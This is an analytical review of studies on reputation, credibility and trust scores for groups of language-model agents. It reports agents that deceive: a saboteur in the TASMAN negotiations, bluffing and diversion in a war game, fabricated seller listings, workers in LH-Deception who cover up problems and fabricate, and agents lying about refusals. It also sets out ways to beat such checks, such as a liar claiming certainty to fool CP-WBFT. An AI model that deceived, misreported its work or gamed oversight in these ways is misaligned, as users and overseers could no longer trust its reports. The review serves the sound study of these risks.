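An agent gains credibility when the theory it supports attracts more support. Each theory has a *social signal*, which rises when its share of support grows and rises faster when its supporters are credible. A penalty holds the signal down if a surge of support comes from agents with little credibility. After each round, an agent gains or loses credibility according to the change in its theory's signal, with a bonus for supporting the theory early. For the same rise in the signal, an agent gains about one and a half times as much credibility when its theory has 10% of the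 resources as when it has 90%.

In the simulation, Credibility Governance moved the group steadily from the false theory to the true one over 30 rounds. With no governance, the group improved slowly. With upvotes or staking, it moved further from the truth because the false theory's early popularity attracted more support. The group also recovered best from a burst of misinformation under Credibility Governance. The mechanism helped most at moderate levels of noise, and when noise was extreme, all four mechanisms did little better than chance. Credibility Governance also tolerated a larger share of deliberate attackers than upvotes or staking before accuracy collapsed.

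But an agent gains credibility by supporting what other agents are coming to support, whether or not it is true, so the score tracks the truth only if the other agents are moving toward it. In these simulations they had help, because the true theory had an advantage that agents could observe and ten of its thirty initial supporters were very hard to dissuade. If progress had been too noisy to reveal the truth, the same formula might have raised the credibility of a stubborn minority for supporting a false theory.

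He and colleagues also tried basing scores on the theories' progress, which worked much worse. One possible reason is that resources speed up progress in the simulation, and the false theory starts with most of them. At the start of its growth phase, the false theory advances by about 1.02 units per round with 70% of the resources, compared with 0.99 for the true theory with 30%. Agents supporting the false theory would therefore earn higher scores for progress that their own votes had produced. The manufacturer could make a similar mistake if it judged suppliers by their recent growth, which depends partly on its own orders.

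Most agents in this study are mistaken rather than dishonest, so it is mainly evidence about correcting errors. He and colleagues note that they have not tested attackers who build credibility and then exploit it, or groups that coordinate their support through bribes.

### Hidden votes did more than reputation

*Deliberative Curation*, the protocol for shared knowledge bases, also updates reputations by agreement. Agents vote on whether to accept new entries, and each agent's voting weight combines a beta score with a global EigenTrust score. An agent's reputation rises when its vote matches the weighted majority. If the group later retracts an accepted entry, every agent that approved it takes a large penalty, the strongest correction in the system.

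Steven Johnson, the protocol's author, tested it on 100 simulated agents that followed fixed rules rather than running on language models. In the milder scenario, 40% of the agents were honest, and the rest included lazy agents that approved everything, malicious agents, and agents that built up trust before exploiting it. In the harsher scenario, only 25% were honest. The table shows the share of accepted entries that were good.

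| | Milder scenario | Harsher scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50.9% | 43.0% |
| One curator decides | 69.0% | 62.1% |
| Majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Full protocol without reputation | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Full protocol without hidden votes | 74.4% | 72.1% |

Reputation improved group decisions by 3.2 percentage points in the milder scenario and 6.9 in the harsher one. Hiding each agent's vote until all the others had voted improved them more, by 8.2 and 8.6 points. One reason is that a tenth of the simulated agents copied whichever voter had the highest reputation, which they can't do if that vote is hidden. A real group might contain more or fewer imitators, which would change the size of the effect. Still, the result suggests that visible reputations have a drawback, because imitators can use them to choose whom to copy.

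The simulation doesn't show that reputation can overcome a dishonest majority in general. Johnson describes the argument for the protocol as circular, since honest agents gain reputation only if they already hold most of the weight. If dishonest agents held most of it, the same rule would raise their scores and lower those of honest agents. Malicious agents made up only 20% of the group even in the harsher scenario, and many of the other non-honest agents were lazy or broken rather than hostile.

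Johnson also applied the protocol to real votes from Community Notes, where users of the social network X rate the helpfulness of notes added to posts. He replayed about 202,000 ratings of 1,670 notes and checked how often each method reached the same verdict as the programme. Reputation made almost no difference overall, with 98.9% agreement for the protocol and 99.1% for a majority vote. The protocol did better on notes with 5 to 15 ratings (99.5% against 98.0%) and worse on notes with more than 200 (95.0% against 98.2%). This makes sense if most raters are honest. Weighting votes by reputation helps when there are few of them, because a single bad vote can change the result, but errors largely cancel out across hundreds of votes, so weighting mostly discards good information.

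### Confidence instead of a record

A group that has no record of its members' past answers might instead use their confidence in the current one. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed such a method, CP-WBFT, in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*. BFT stands for *Byzantine fault tolerance*, a computer network's ability to reach the right decision even if some of its members fail or behave maliciously. Classical methods work only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty, but Zheng and colleagues report success with six of seven members faulty.

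Each agent first adopts the answer of any more confident neighbour. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence among its supporters, and the number of supporters matters only in a tie. In one example, the group correctly answers 6 because the one agent giving that answer has a confidence of 0.656, while the six agents answering 18 have a confidence of 0.005 each.

These confidence figures came from a *probe*, a small program trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. With the probe, the group in every network tested correctly answered all ten maths questions and all ten safety questions, which test whether a model refuses requests appropriately. When the agents stated their own confidence instead, the group still got 90% to 100% of the maths questions right but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions.

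However, the six "malicious" agents ran on weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo in place of GPT-4o mini, and weren't trying to mislead anyone. The researchers chose questions that weaker models tend to get wrong. In the maths tests where agents stated their confidence, 59% to 70% of the agents' answers were correct before they exchanged any messages, so most of the "malicious" agents must often have been right.

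The method therefore filters out mistakes by agents that report low confidence. A liar could get past it by claiming to be certain. If the liar reported a confidence of 1.00 and six honest agents agreed on a different answer at 0.95 each, the rule would choose the liar's answer, because it compares the average confidence in each answer and ignores how many agents gave it. The probe would make this harder, but it has only learned to recognise a model's mistakes, and a lying model may have the right answer and deliberately give another. The probe also needs access to the model's internal activity, which would probably be unavailable if the adviser belonged to another company.

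### Do agents use the scores they see?

A central program or coordinator applies the weights in most of these systems and in MiniRep, the debate method of Zhang and colleagues. But agents from different companies may not have a coordinator they all trust, and would then have to interpret the scores themselves.

Language models can usually tell from a track record which agent is most reliable. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models had to pick the most reliable of four peers based on the peers' past answers. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, most models picked correctly more than 90% of the time. On the harder science questions of GPQA, frontier models were right more than 85% of the time, while two small Qwen models were right 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

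Agents that know whom to trust don't always give better answers. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) found that giving agents a memory of their peers changed which ones they consulted, but did not detect any improvement in their answers. One possible reason is that each agent revises its own answer after consulting a peer, so it can ask the right peer and still ignore the advice.

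Agents can also trust a visible credential too much. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a model followed a majority of its peers to a wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no labels, and 23.5% of the time when they had a safety credential. This rose to 35.8% when one more peer gave the right answer but lacked the credential, so a lone dissenter with lower standing apparently made the model more likely to follow the majority. The credential was a label, not a record of past answers, but a high credibility score might have the same effect when the agents that hold it are wrong.

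### The trust-agreement gap

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of agents using scores. Its framework, TASMAN, puts five agents through a series of 20 negotiations. The agents represent parties such as a company, a city transport department and a privacy coalition. In each negotiation, they have up to 15 rounds to settle five issues with four options each, and a deal passes if four of the five agents accept it. A deal that would satisfy all the honest parties always exists.

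One of the five agents has a secret goal of making every negotiation fail. It can vote against reasonable deals and propose unreasonable ones, but it has to give reasons that fit its cover identity. Some of the honest agents are *hard bargainers*, which hold out for more than the minimum they could accept, and their behaviour can look much like sabotage.

After each negotiation, every agent updates a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others. The agents don't remember the earlier conversations, so these scores are all they take into the next negotiation. The study compares three ways to compute the scores. In the first, the agent counts good and bad behaviour, and a version of the beta formula turns the counts into a score. In the second, the agent follows a fixed rubric, and in the third it uses criteria it chooses itself.

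All three methods exposed the adversary quickly. In the setting with two hard bargainers, the honest agents ranked the adversary least trustworthy in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments by the fifth negotiation. No method was best for both of the study's main models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with its own criteria and Grok 4.1 Fast with the rubric. The beta formula came second for both and was the only method that always identified the adversary in at least 89% of assessments.

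The next question was whether the agents would reach more deals. Some agents saw only the scores and a general definition of trust. Others also received instructions on how to interpret the scores and use them when proposing and voting. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal when agents used their own criteria for trust. In the last column, agents received the same instructions but random scores.

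| | No scores | Scores only | Scores and instructions | Random scores and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 46.5% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% | 33.5% |
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% | 55.5% |

Scores alone did not significantly raise the share of deals for either model under any of the three methods. With instructions, Grok reached up to 23 percentage points more deals than with no scores. Gemini gained 16 points in one setting and nothing in the other, although its trust scores were more accurate overall. The instructions weren't enough by themselves, since they made no statistically significant difference when the scores were random (last column compared with the first).

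Sarker and colleagues call the unused potential the *trust-agreement gap*. It is the difference between the highest agreement rate a model could reach with the trust scores it has, given the best possible instructions, and the rate it does reach. Nobody can test all possible instructions, but any instructions that raise the rate show that the gap is at least as large as the increase.

Instructions might also have led agents to form better scores. To rule this out, the researchers took the scores that Grok agents had formed without instructions and gave them to Grok agents that had instructions. With one hard bargainer and the beta formula, the share of deals rose from 35.5% to 66.0%. With the other two methods, it rose by 28 and 16.5 percentage points. The agents without instructions therefore had the information they needed but had not acted on it. With two hard bargainers, the gains were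 3.5 to 8 points and could have been due to chance.

The agents' private reasoning helps explain this. A deal needs four votes and the adversary can be expected to refuse, so any honest agent can block it. When Gemini agents negotiated with trust scores and two hard bargainers in the group, about 90% of the failed negotiations included at least one deal that was acceptable to every honest party but failed because a single hard bargainer joined the adversary in voting against it. For Grok, the figure was up to 48%. That hard bargainer had usually identified the adversary, but it realised in only 0.8% of cases that the adversary's refusal made its own vote decisive.

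When given instructions, Grok's hard bargainers more often reasoned that the adversary would keep blocking and that they should settle with the parties they trusted. Gemini's hard bargainers mostly disregarded their trust scores. One Gemini agent wrote that its high trust in the proposer did not oblige it to accept the deal.

The agents did use the trust scores to filter proposals. They accepted 15% to 28% of the adversary's proposals, compared with 48% to 60% of those from honest parties. But the adversary did most of its damage by voting, and the scores didn't affect how much its vote counted.

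Weighting the votes might not have helped much either. Suppose the four honest parties had scores of 0.78 and the adversary 0.45, which is roughly what the beta formula produced. If one hard bargainer and the adversary voted against a deal, the other three would have 66% of the total weight, compared with 60% in an unweighted vote. The deal would still fail under a rule that requires 80%. Removing the adversary would work better. The remaining four could then pass a deal despite one holdout, provided the rule still required the votes of all parties but one.

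TASMAN's scores also depend more on how agents negotiate than on whether they tell the truth. The adversary deceives the others about its aims, but four of the five measures in the rubric concern obstruction, such as how often a party casts the vote that defeats a deal. Only the fifth compares a party's votes with its public statements. When agents chose their own criteria, they gave about three quarters of the weight to consistency with stated priorities and willingness to compromise. An agent could lie about facts and still score well on both, while a truthful agent could score badly by refusing to compromise.

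Gemini agents using the rubric often distrusted honest parties. When they voted on a proposal from a party they distrusted, that party was the adversary in only 27% to 30% of cases. Most of the others were hard bargainers that had not lied about wanting a deal but had voted against too many deals.

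## Do agents lie less when others can see their record?

The liars in Ebrahimi and colleagues' teams and in TASMAN had orders to do harm, so a score could not have deterred them. To test whether a record deters lying, researchers need to let agents choose what to say, then count their lies in the same situation with and without a visible record. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* does this in a game of war and pollution.

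### A game of announced attacks

Twenty agents, all running on GPT-5 mini, play for up to 40 turns. They are connected in a random network, where each has about five neighbours on average and can see their holdings. An agent owns military blocks and two kinds of industrial blocks, polluting and green. It can attack one neighbour per turn. If an agent with 8 military blocks attacks one with 5, both lose 5, and the attacker can take up to 3 industrial blocks. An agent with no industrial blocks left is out of the game.

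Polluting industry uses up the shared biosphere, and so does any military force beyond what an agent's green industry can offset. If the biosphere runs out, all the agents lose. The researchers falsely told the agents that green industry could restore the biosphere.

On each turn, an agent can tell its neighbours whom it will attack next turn, or that it will attack nobody. The researchers compared about 18,700 of these announcements with what the agents then did, and sorted the announcements into five types.

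| Type | Announcement | Next turn | Counted as a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest peace | No attack | No attack | No |
| Honest threat | Attack on A | Attacks A | No |
| Bluff | Attack on A | No attack | Yes |
| Diversion | Attack on A | Attacks B | Yes |
| Backstab | No attack | Attacks A | Yes |

The researchers varied whether they told the agents that they were allowed to lie, and whether they showed each agent a summary of how truthful each neighbour had been, based on how well its past announcements matched its actions. They tested all four combinations with three starting sizes of the biosphere.

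When agents did not have permission to lie, 44% of their announcements were false, compared with 65% when they did. Nearly all the false announcements were bluffs or diversions. With permission, diversions doubled from 17% to 34% of all announcements, while bluffs rose only from about 26% to about 30%. Backstabs stayed between 0.4% and 2%.

The record left the overall share of false announcements largely unchanged. It made backstabs rarer, but even eliminating them would have lowered the total by at most two percentage points. Yet the groups did better with the record. The biosphere ran out in 13% of runs without the record and in none with it. Survival also rose slightly, from 26% to 32% of agents when they had no permission to lie and from 40% to 47% when they did, although the number of attacks hardly changed.

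Telling agents how much of the biosphere was left also had little effect on how often they lied. Between 65% and 70% of their announcements were false whether or not they had this information, but agents who had it bluffed more and used fewer diversions.

### Were the broken announcements lies?

An agent announces an attack one turn ahead and sees its neighbours' new holdings before it acts. Suppose it has 8 military blocks and threatens a neighbour that has 5. The neighbour responds by building up to 9. The attack would now fail, so the agent attacks somebody else, or nobody. The study counts this as a diversion or a bluff. Some of the 44% are probably changes of plan like this one, which a record of truthfulness might not prevent. The researchers could have checked by privately asking each agent what it intended to do when it made the announcement.

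Changes of plan don't easily explain the effect of permission, though. Being allowed to lie gives an agent no more reason to change its plans, so most of the extra 21 percentage points are probably deliberate lies. If the record had deterred just these lies, the average over runs with and without permission would have fallen from about 55% to about 44%, and the researchers would have noticed a drop of that size.

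The record may have failed to deter lying because liars had little to lose. An agent with a bad record didn't lose any blocks, and its neighbours were free to ignore the record. So v, the value of the influence a liar loses in the earlier deterrence condition, may have been close to zero. A reputation for truthful threats is of little use to an attacker, because an accurate warning gives the target time to arm. A reputation for keeping the peace is more useful, because neighbours that believe a promise of peace have less reason to strike first. This may be why only backstabs declined.

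It is also unclear whether the agents knew that others could see their record. The published description mentions only that each agent saw summaries about its neighbours, so agents may have had to infer that their neighbours saw summaries about them. A fixed penalty that agents know about, like the reputation penalties for marketplace agents in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), would be a stronger test of deterrence.

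The evidence that the record helped the group is also fairly weak. The published percentages fit 30 runs with the record and 30 without, which would make the 13% four runs. If the record made no difference, all four would still fall in the same condition by chance about one time in nine. The agents also preserved more of the biosphere with the record, which makes a real benefit more likely. The 18,700 announcements are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be, because announcements within a run influence one another and all of them came from one model.

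### How a group can gain while its members keep lying

If the benefit is real, it probably arose because the record changed how agents responded to each other's claims. Suppose an agent has 10 green blocks and a neighbour that carries out only half of its threats. If the agent believes every threat, it might build 16 military blocks, 6 more than its green blocks can offset, and use up 6 blocks of the biosphere every turn. If it knows the neighbour's record, it might build only 12 and use up 2. For 20 agents over 40 turns, the difference comes to 3,200 blocks, more than half of the smallest starting biosphere of 6,000. The neighbours would bluff as often as before, but their bluffs would do less damage because the listeners, rather than a formula, would filter them.

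The study didn't test this explanation, and there are others. Just mentioning truthfulness may have made agents more cautious, whatever the summaries said about it. Researchers could test this by showing agents random summaries, as Sarker and colleagues did with trust scores. The state of the biosphere is a poor measure of honesty in this game, because allowing agents to lie also helped preserve it.

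### Studies that track trust without varying it

Some longer simulations measure deception while agents form opinions of one another. In *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a worker agent did 14 consulting tasks for a start-up. A supervisor agent gave feedback and kept a trust score for the worker, between −1 and 1. Random setbacks, such as missing survey data, gave the worker reasons to cover up problems. Afterwards, a separate language model read the whole history and flagged deceptive steps. The share of steps it flagged ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for an early-2025 version of DeepSeek V3.

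The supervisor had much less trust in the models that deceived more. But it kept a trust score in every run, so the study can't show whether being trusted or distrusted changes how often an agent lies. Deception may not even be what caused the distrust, because a weaker model may do worse work, which lowers the supervisor's trust and also gives the model more to hide.

Criticism alone often didn't stop the deception. The supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to give an identifying number when it cited documents. The model kept leaving it out and eventually claimed to have "internalized" the requirements while still citing incorrectly. Xu and colleagues found that workers frequently ignored feedback, and that small departures from the instructions could grow into fabrication. The supervisor kept a record in every run, so we can't tell whether the workers would have deceived it more without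 one.

*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) used a party game in which three of ten agents secretly try to eliminate the others. The group discusses its suspicions and votes out one agent each round. All the agents keep a memory of past events and of whom they suspect, so this study didn't vary the record either. The traitors were also told to deceive, and the study measured how well they did rather than how often they lied.

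On average, 93% of the traitors survived when all the agents ran on GPT-4o, compared with 33% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. Only 10% of the votes cast by honest GPT-4o agents went to a traitor, whereas random guessing would find one 37.5% of the time in the first vote. Each model was tested in only ten games, but in these games the honest agents' memories didn't protect them from persuasive liars.

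### Studies that vary reputation but measure cooperation

Other researchers have varied whether others can see an agent's record, but looked mainly at cooperation. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) used the prisoner's dilemma. In this two-player game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers told the agent in half of the trials that its choice would go on a public record for future opponents to see, and in the other half that its choice was anonymous.

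The public record raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points among three reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and by 3.9 points among two ordinary chat models. All five were small open-weight models. Each trial lasted one round, so no future opponent saw the record, and the agents were reacting only to what the researchers told them.

The agents responded much more strongly to their opponent's record than to others seeing their own. The reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with opponents with good reputations than with bad ones, and the chat models 37 points more often. The two effects are not strictly comparable, since one depends on how good or bad the opponents' records were. Still, the models apparently judged others by their records more readily than they protected their own, which would make filtering easier to achieve than deterrence.

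The models' written reasoning suggests one cause. In a repeated version of the game, one model often considered each round in isolation, which gave it no reason to care about its reputation. It calculated that if the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p points and defecting earns 4p + 1, so defecting always earns more.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, gave 20 agents a complete reputation system called RepuNet. The agents wrote assessments of one another, scored each other between −1 and 1, gossiped, and could cut ties with agents they distrusted. Over the last five rounds of each of three games, cooperation averaged 93%, 85% and 98% with the system, and 9%, 19% and 17% without it. Removing only the gossip made little difference, but removing only the reputations cut cooperation to between 26% and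 46%.

The third of these games comes close to measuring lies. One agent proposes how to divide the proceeds of an investment, a second agent puts in the money, and the first then keeps or breaks the agreement. But agents could also choose their partners by reputation, and if investors avoid agents that break agreements, fewer agreements will be broken even if no agent becomes more honest. Ren and colleagues found that cooperative agents formed clusters and isolated the others, so some of the improvement may have come from this isolation.

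### Gossip and honest self-reports

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ruled out this kind of sorting by assigning partners at random. In its main game, one agent can give up 1 unit so that its partner gets 5. The two never meet again, and each agent alternates between giving and receiving. In the version with gossip, the receiver then tells the whole group what it thinks of the giver's conduct.

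If others help only agents with a good reputation, an agent that gives loses 1 unit now and gains 5 in the next round. Giving is therefore worthwhile whenever the agent values the next round at least a fifth as much as this one, provided the game has no known end. Without gossip, the group never finds out who gave, so an agent never benefits from giving.

Two reasoning models followed this prediction closely. Without gossip, o4-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 never gave anything. With gossip, they gave 98% and 100% of the time. These figures were 97% and 80% when the researchers told them that each round was worth half as much as the one before, and 1% and 0% when it was worth a tenth as much. With gossip but a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to give. This is good evidence of deterrence, since these models changed their behaviour only when they had something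 to lose. GPT-4o mini, a chat model, gave every time, even when later rounds were worth almost nothing.

The agents also had to know how others would read the record. Zhu and colleagues replaced the written gossip with a signal of 0 or 1. With no explanation of the numbers, o4-mini gave only 20% of the time, but it gave 99% of the time when told that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning. A credibility score may fail in the same way if agents see only a number and don't know how others will respond to it.

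These results measure refusals to help, which are not lies. In another version, givers could also report their own actions to the group, truthfully or not, while receivers continued to gossip. The last column of the table shows the estimated share of refusals that agents admitted, assuming that agents that gave always said so.

| Model | Gave | Reported truthfully | Refusals admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
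| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | No refusals |
| o4-mini | 94% | 97% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 91% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 73% | 88% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 90% | 66% |
| Kimi K2 | 22% | 49% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 36% | 36% |

The models that gave most also reported most truthfully, largely because they had few refusals to hide. GPT-4o mini reported truthfully 91% of the time, but it apparently lied about nearly all of its few refusals. Gossip may therefore have reduced lying indirectly, by encouraging agents to behave in ways they didn't need to lie about. Zhu and colleagues didn't run this version without gossip, so they didn't test whether gossip made agents more honest.

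Some agents lied even though they expected the receiver to expose them. One Qwen agent argued that nobody had a track record in the first round, so the group would not know whom to believe. Gossip also seems to have had less effect on several models when givers could report on their own actions. Llama 4 Maverick gave 94% of the time when only receivers could report, and 15% of the time when givers could too.

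## Do agents lie less when lies cost them customers?

In most of the experiments in the previous section, a liar with a bad record had little to lose. A seller in an online market can lose customers, because buyers can see its rating and go elsewhere. Mingdai Yang and colleagues simulated such a market in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. Their study is the closest test here of whether losing a reputation deters lying, because they switched the penalty on and off and counted the false claims sellers then made.

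### A market in which nobody checks the claims

Each seller is a language model that writes a listing for one product from a real brand's catalogue. It receives some of the product's true attributes and its rivals' current listings, then chooses which attributes to advertise. A simulated buyer picks the listing with the most desirable attributes. If the seller adds an attribute that the product's full record doesn't support, such as "waterproof" for an ordinary jacket, the researchers count it as a fabrication. The fabrication rate is the share of added attributes that are fabrications. A seller may not have evidence that a fabricated attribute is false, but it has no evidence that the attribute is true, so the fabrication rate comes close to measuring lies.

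The platform that runs the market has access only to buyers' complaints, never to the product records. Complaints are unreliable because some misled buyers never complain and about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

The simulated buyer follows a fixed rule, so Yang and colleagues checked whether language-model buyers would be harder to fool. They showed four models an honest listing and a second listing for the same product with invented features added. When only one feature was invented, three of the models almost always chose the dishonest listing, and Gemma 3 27B chose it 80% of the time. This isn't very surprising, since a buyer that can't check the features has no obvious reason to prefer fewer of them.

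### Asking sellers to be honest

The researchers first tried telling sellers to be honest, using six instructions that ranged from a polite request to a strict ban on invented attributes. Each was paired with an instruction to beat the competition. Depending on the model and the wording, sellers fabricated 43% to 93% of the attributes they added, compared with 82% to 99% without an honesty instruction. With a different competitive instruction, the ranges were 52% to 83% with an honesty instruction and 65% to 88% without one.

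The only wording that made a large difference warned sellers that misled buyers would complain and that their reputation would fall. Under the first competitive instruction, the warning lowered the fabricated share of additions to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Llama 3.3 70B still fabricated 72% of its additions and Gemma 81%.

However, these sellers' competitive instructions conflicted with the request for honesty. One called beating competitors the seller's "ONLY objective". The other ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could reasonably apply to that request. The high rates therefore partly reflect which instruction each model followed.

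All four models also date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones can behave differently when nothing in the prompt pushes them to exaggerate. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which agents trade with and rate one another. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each controlled 20 of the 100 agents in a series of week-long runs. In 15 runs with the ordinary prompt, which told agents to describe the condition of their items truthfully, they tried to overstate it in only nine listings. When the researchers added instructions to exploit other traders, this rose to 1,056 listings. GPT-5.4 accounted for 677 of these and GPT-5.5 for only three.

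That comparison covers only the condition grade in each listing, not the free text. The models were less reliable in other ways, and all five promised the same item to several buyers even under the ordinary prompt. Wang and colleagues didn't vary the ratings, so their study doesn't show whether reputation kept the sellers honest.

### A penalty based on complaints

Since instructions worked poorly in their market, Yang and colleagues designed a reputation penalty called CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty). Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which it sees as a rating of zero to five stars. Sellers with lower ratings get fewer buyers. After each round, the reputation recovers part of the distance to 1, and the platform then subtracts

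penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the seller's complaint rate, τ is the complaint rate the platform allows without penalty, c sets the overall strength of the penalty, and λ sets how much more severe the penalty is for highly rated sellers.

The last factor protects honest sellers. Under a flat penalty of 3 times the complaint rate, an honest seller with 5% mistaken complaints would lose 0.15 of its reputation score each round. If reputations also recovered half the distance to 1 each round, the seller's would settle at 0.70, or three and a half stars, where the recovery cancels the loss. CARP instead forgives complaint rates up to τ, which was about 7.5% in the experiments. The honest seller therefore loses nothing, and the platform can make c large enough to hurt liars.

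CARP's forgiveness band worked as intended. Honest sellers kept 100% of their sales under CARP, but only 89% when the researchers removed the band. They kept 96% under each of three standard methods, including beta reputation, and 91% under a strong flat penalty.

To choose τ, the platform needs to know how often satisfied buyers complain. It can estimate this from the sellers with the lowest complaint rates, as long as enough sellers are nearly honest. If most sellers lie, it may mistake the complaints about them for background noise and forgive too much.

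The middle factor, 1 + λr, compensates for buyers examining trusted sellers' claims less closely. Suppose a listing misleads everyone who buys from it, and 92% of buyers complain if the seller has no stars but only 20% if it has five. Under a flat penalty, the seller with no stars would lose 4.6 times as much reputation as the five-star seller for the same lies. With λ at 3.6, CARP multiplies the five-star seller's penalty by 4.6, which removes the difference.

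The correction isn't exact, because the platform exempts the same 7.5 points from the penalty at every rating. In this example, the seller with no stars has 84.5 points of complaints above the band and the five-star seller has 12.5. Multiplying 12.5 by 4.6 gives 57.5, so the five-star seller's penalty is still about two thirds of the other seller's.

The platform also can't measure how much less closely buyers examine trusted sellers, because it never learns which buyers were misled. The researchers had to assume a rate, and their simulated buyers behaved in line with it. In KnownLieBench, distrustful customers noticed lies 2.25 times as often as trusting ones, which would imply a λ of only 1.25. This rough comparison suggests that a real platform shouldn't simply copy the value of 3.6.

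### The penalty alone changed almost nothing

Under CARP, sellers that draw many complaints lose their customers. This filtering gives buyers some protection even if no seller becomes more honest. To test whether the penalty also deters fabrication, Yang and colleagues ran markets of 30 sellers for six rounds under four conditions.

In the first, sellers faced no penalty for fabrication. In the last, they faced CARP and also received a short note, called SPARC, after any round in which their reputation fell. The note said their rating and sales had fallen because of whatever they had changed in their last listing, and that they should reverse it. It didn't mention honesty or say which attribute to remove. A version with memory kept reminding the seller of this lesson for the rest of the run.

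The other two conditions separated the penalty from the note. Sellers in both received a neutral note that asked them to review how they had organised their listings. It was about as long as the SPARC note and arrived in the same rounds as that note did in the last condition. Only one of the two groups faced CARP.

| What sellers received | Compared with | Change in fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
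| Neutral note, no penalty | Neither | Between −2 and +4 points |
| Neutral note and CARP | Neutral note, no penalty | About 0 |
| SPARC note with memory and CARP | Neutral note, no penalty | −57 and −62 points for the two open models, −17 and −34 for the two closed ones |

The second row matters most for deterrence. These sellers were told to maximise their long-run sales, knew that sales depended on their reputation, and saw their star rating every round. They fabricated, lost stars and customers, and kept fabricating at almost the same rate. The deterrence condition from earlier assumes that an agent weighs what it gains from a lie against what it will lose, but these agents apparently never connected losing stars and customers with lying.

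With a SPARC note that had memory, fabrication fell to 16% for Gemma and 20% for Llama. Without memory, sellers stopped fabricating when their reputation fell, then started again once it recovered. The closed models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, improved less, partly because they had fabricated less to begin with.

The results held across thirty simulated markets. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers, so the study gives little evidence of how much a seller's behaviour would vary between runs of the same market.

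### Did sellers protect their sales or obey the note?

Yang and colleagues interpret the result as self-interested honesty, since sellers fabricated when there was no penalty and held back when it lost them sales. That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because the SPARC note ended with the instruction "Reverse that specific change this round." A seller that only followed this instruction would also have removed its latest fabrications. The memory version also told the seller not to restore the change even after its rating had recovered.

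No condition gave sellers the SPARC note without also penalizing fabrication, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the note's instruction from the effect of the penalty. They could send the same note to sellers that had lost customers for an unrelated reason, such as a rival's discount. A seller that only followed the instruction would undo its last change, even if that meant deleting a true attribute, while a seller that worked out why it had lost customers would keep the change.

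The researchers also classified the reasons sellers wrote for their decisions. Under the penalty with SPARC, sellers blamed a fall in reputation or sales on one of their own claims in 62% to 80% of these reasons. They almost never did so when fabrication carried no penalty. Sellers cited a rule about honesty in at most 13% of the reasons. But sellers had read in the note that their own change caused the fall, so many of those who blamed their own claims may just have been repeating it.

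A comparison with a different message is more informative. Some sellers under CARP received, instead of the SPARC note, the same message every round explaining that unsupported claims lead to complaints, complaints lower the seller's reputation, and a low reputation drives buyers away. This message described the penalty more fully than SPARC did, yet these sellers still fabricated about half of their additions, compared with 6% to 31% under SPARC. In 27% to 69% of cases, they even wrote that one of their claims had lost them sales.

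Explaining the penalty therefore had much less effect than telling sellers, right after a loss, to undo what they had just done. The researchers conclude that a seller has to experience the loss before it changes its behaviour, but sellers given the standing explanation experienced the same kind of loss. They weren't told to reverse course, and their message wasn't timed to follow a loss. The study doesn't show which of these differences mattered more.

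This resembles the trust-agreement gap in TASMAN, where agents correctly identified the saboteur but needed instructions before they acted on that knowledge. A platform that wants to deter lying may therefore have to tell sellers which claim drew complaints, as well as lower their rating. The platform can't ensure the model sees this information, because the seller's operator controls the prompt, but an operator that is losing sales has a good reason to pass it on.

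Operators could also train their agents on the results of past sales, so that the agents learn what sells without needing a note. The effect on honesty would depend on whether lies lose sales. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to sell products to simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. If deceived buyers had left, the same training might have made the models more honest.

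### A seller that exploits the forgiveness band

A platform that forgives some complaints gives sellers room to lie a little. Yang and colleagues tested this by telling a seller that the platform ignored complaints below a certain low rate, but not what that rate was. They instructed the seller to make as many attractive claims as it could while staying just below the limit.

None of the four models managed this. They fabricated 47% to 77% of their additions, well above what the band would hide, and lost their reputation. Under CARP, they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers into choosing a listing they would otherwise have rejected. Beta reputation gave similar results. CUSUM was the worst method, with 52% to 71% of buyers misled. It penalises a seller only after complaints against it build up past a threshold, so the seller could profit between penalties.

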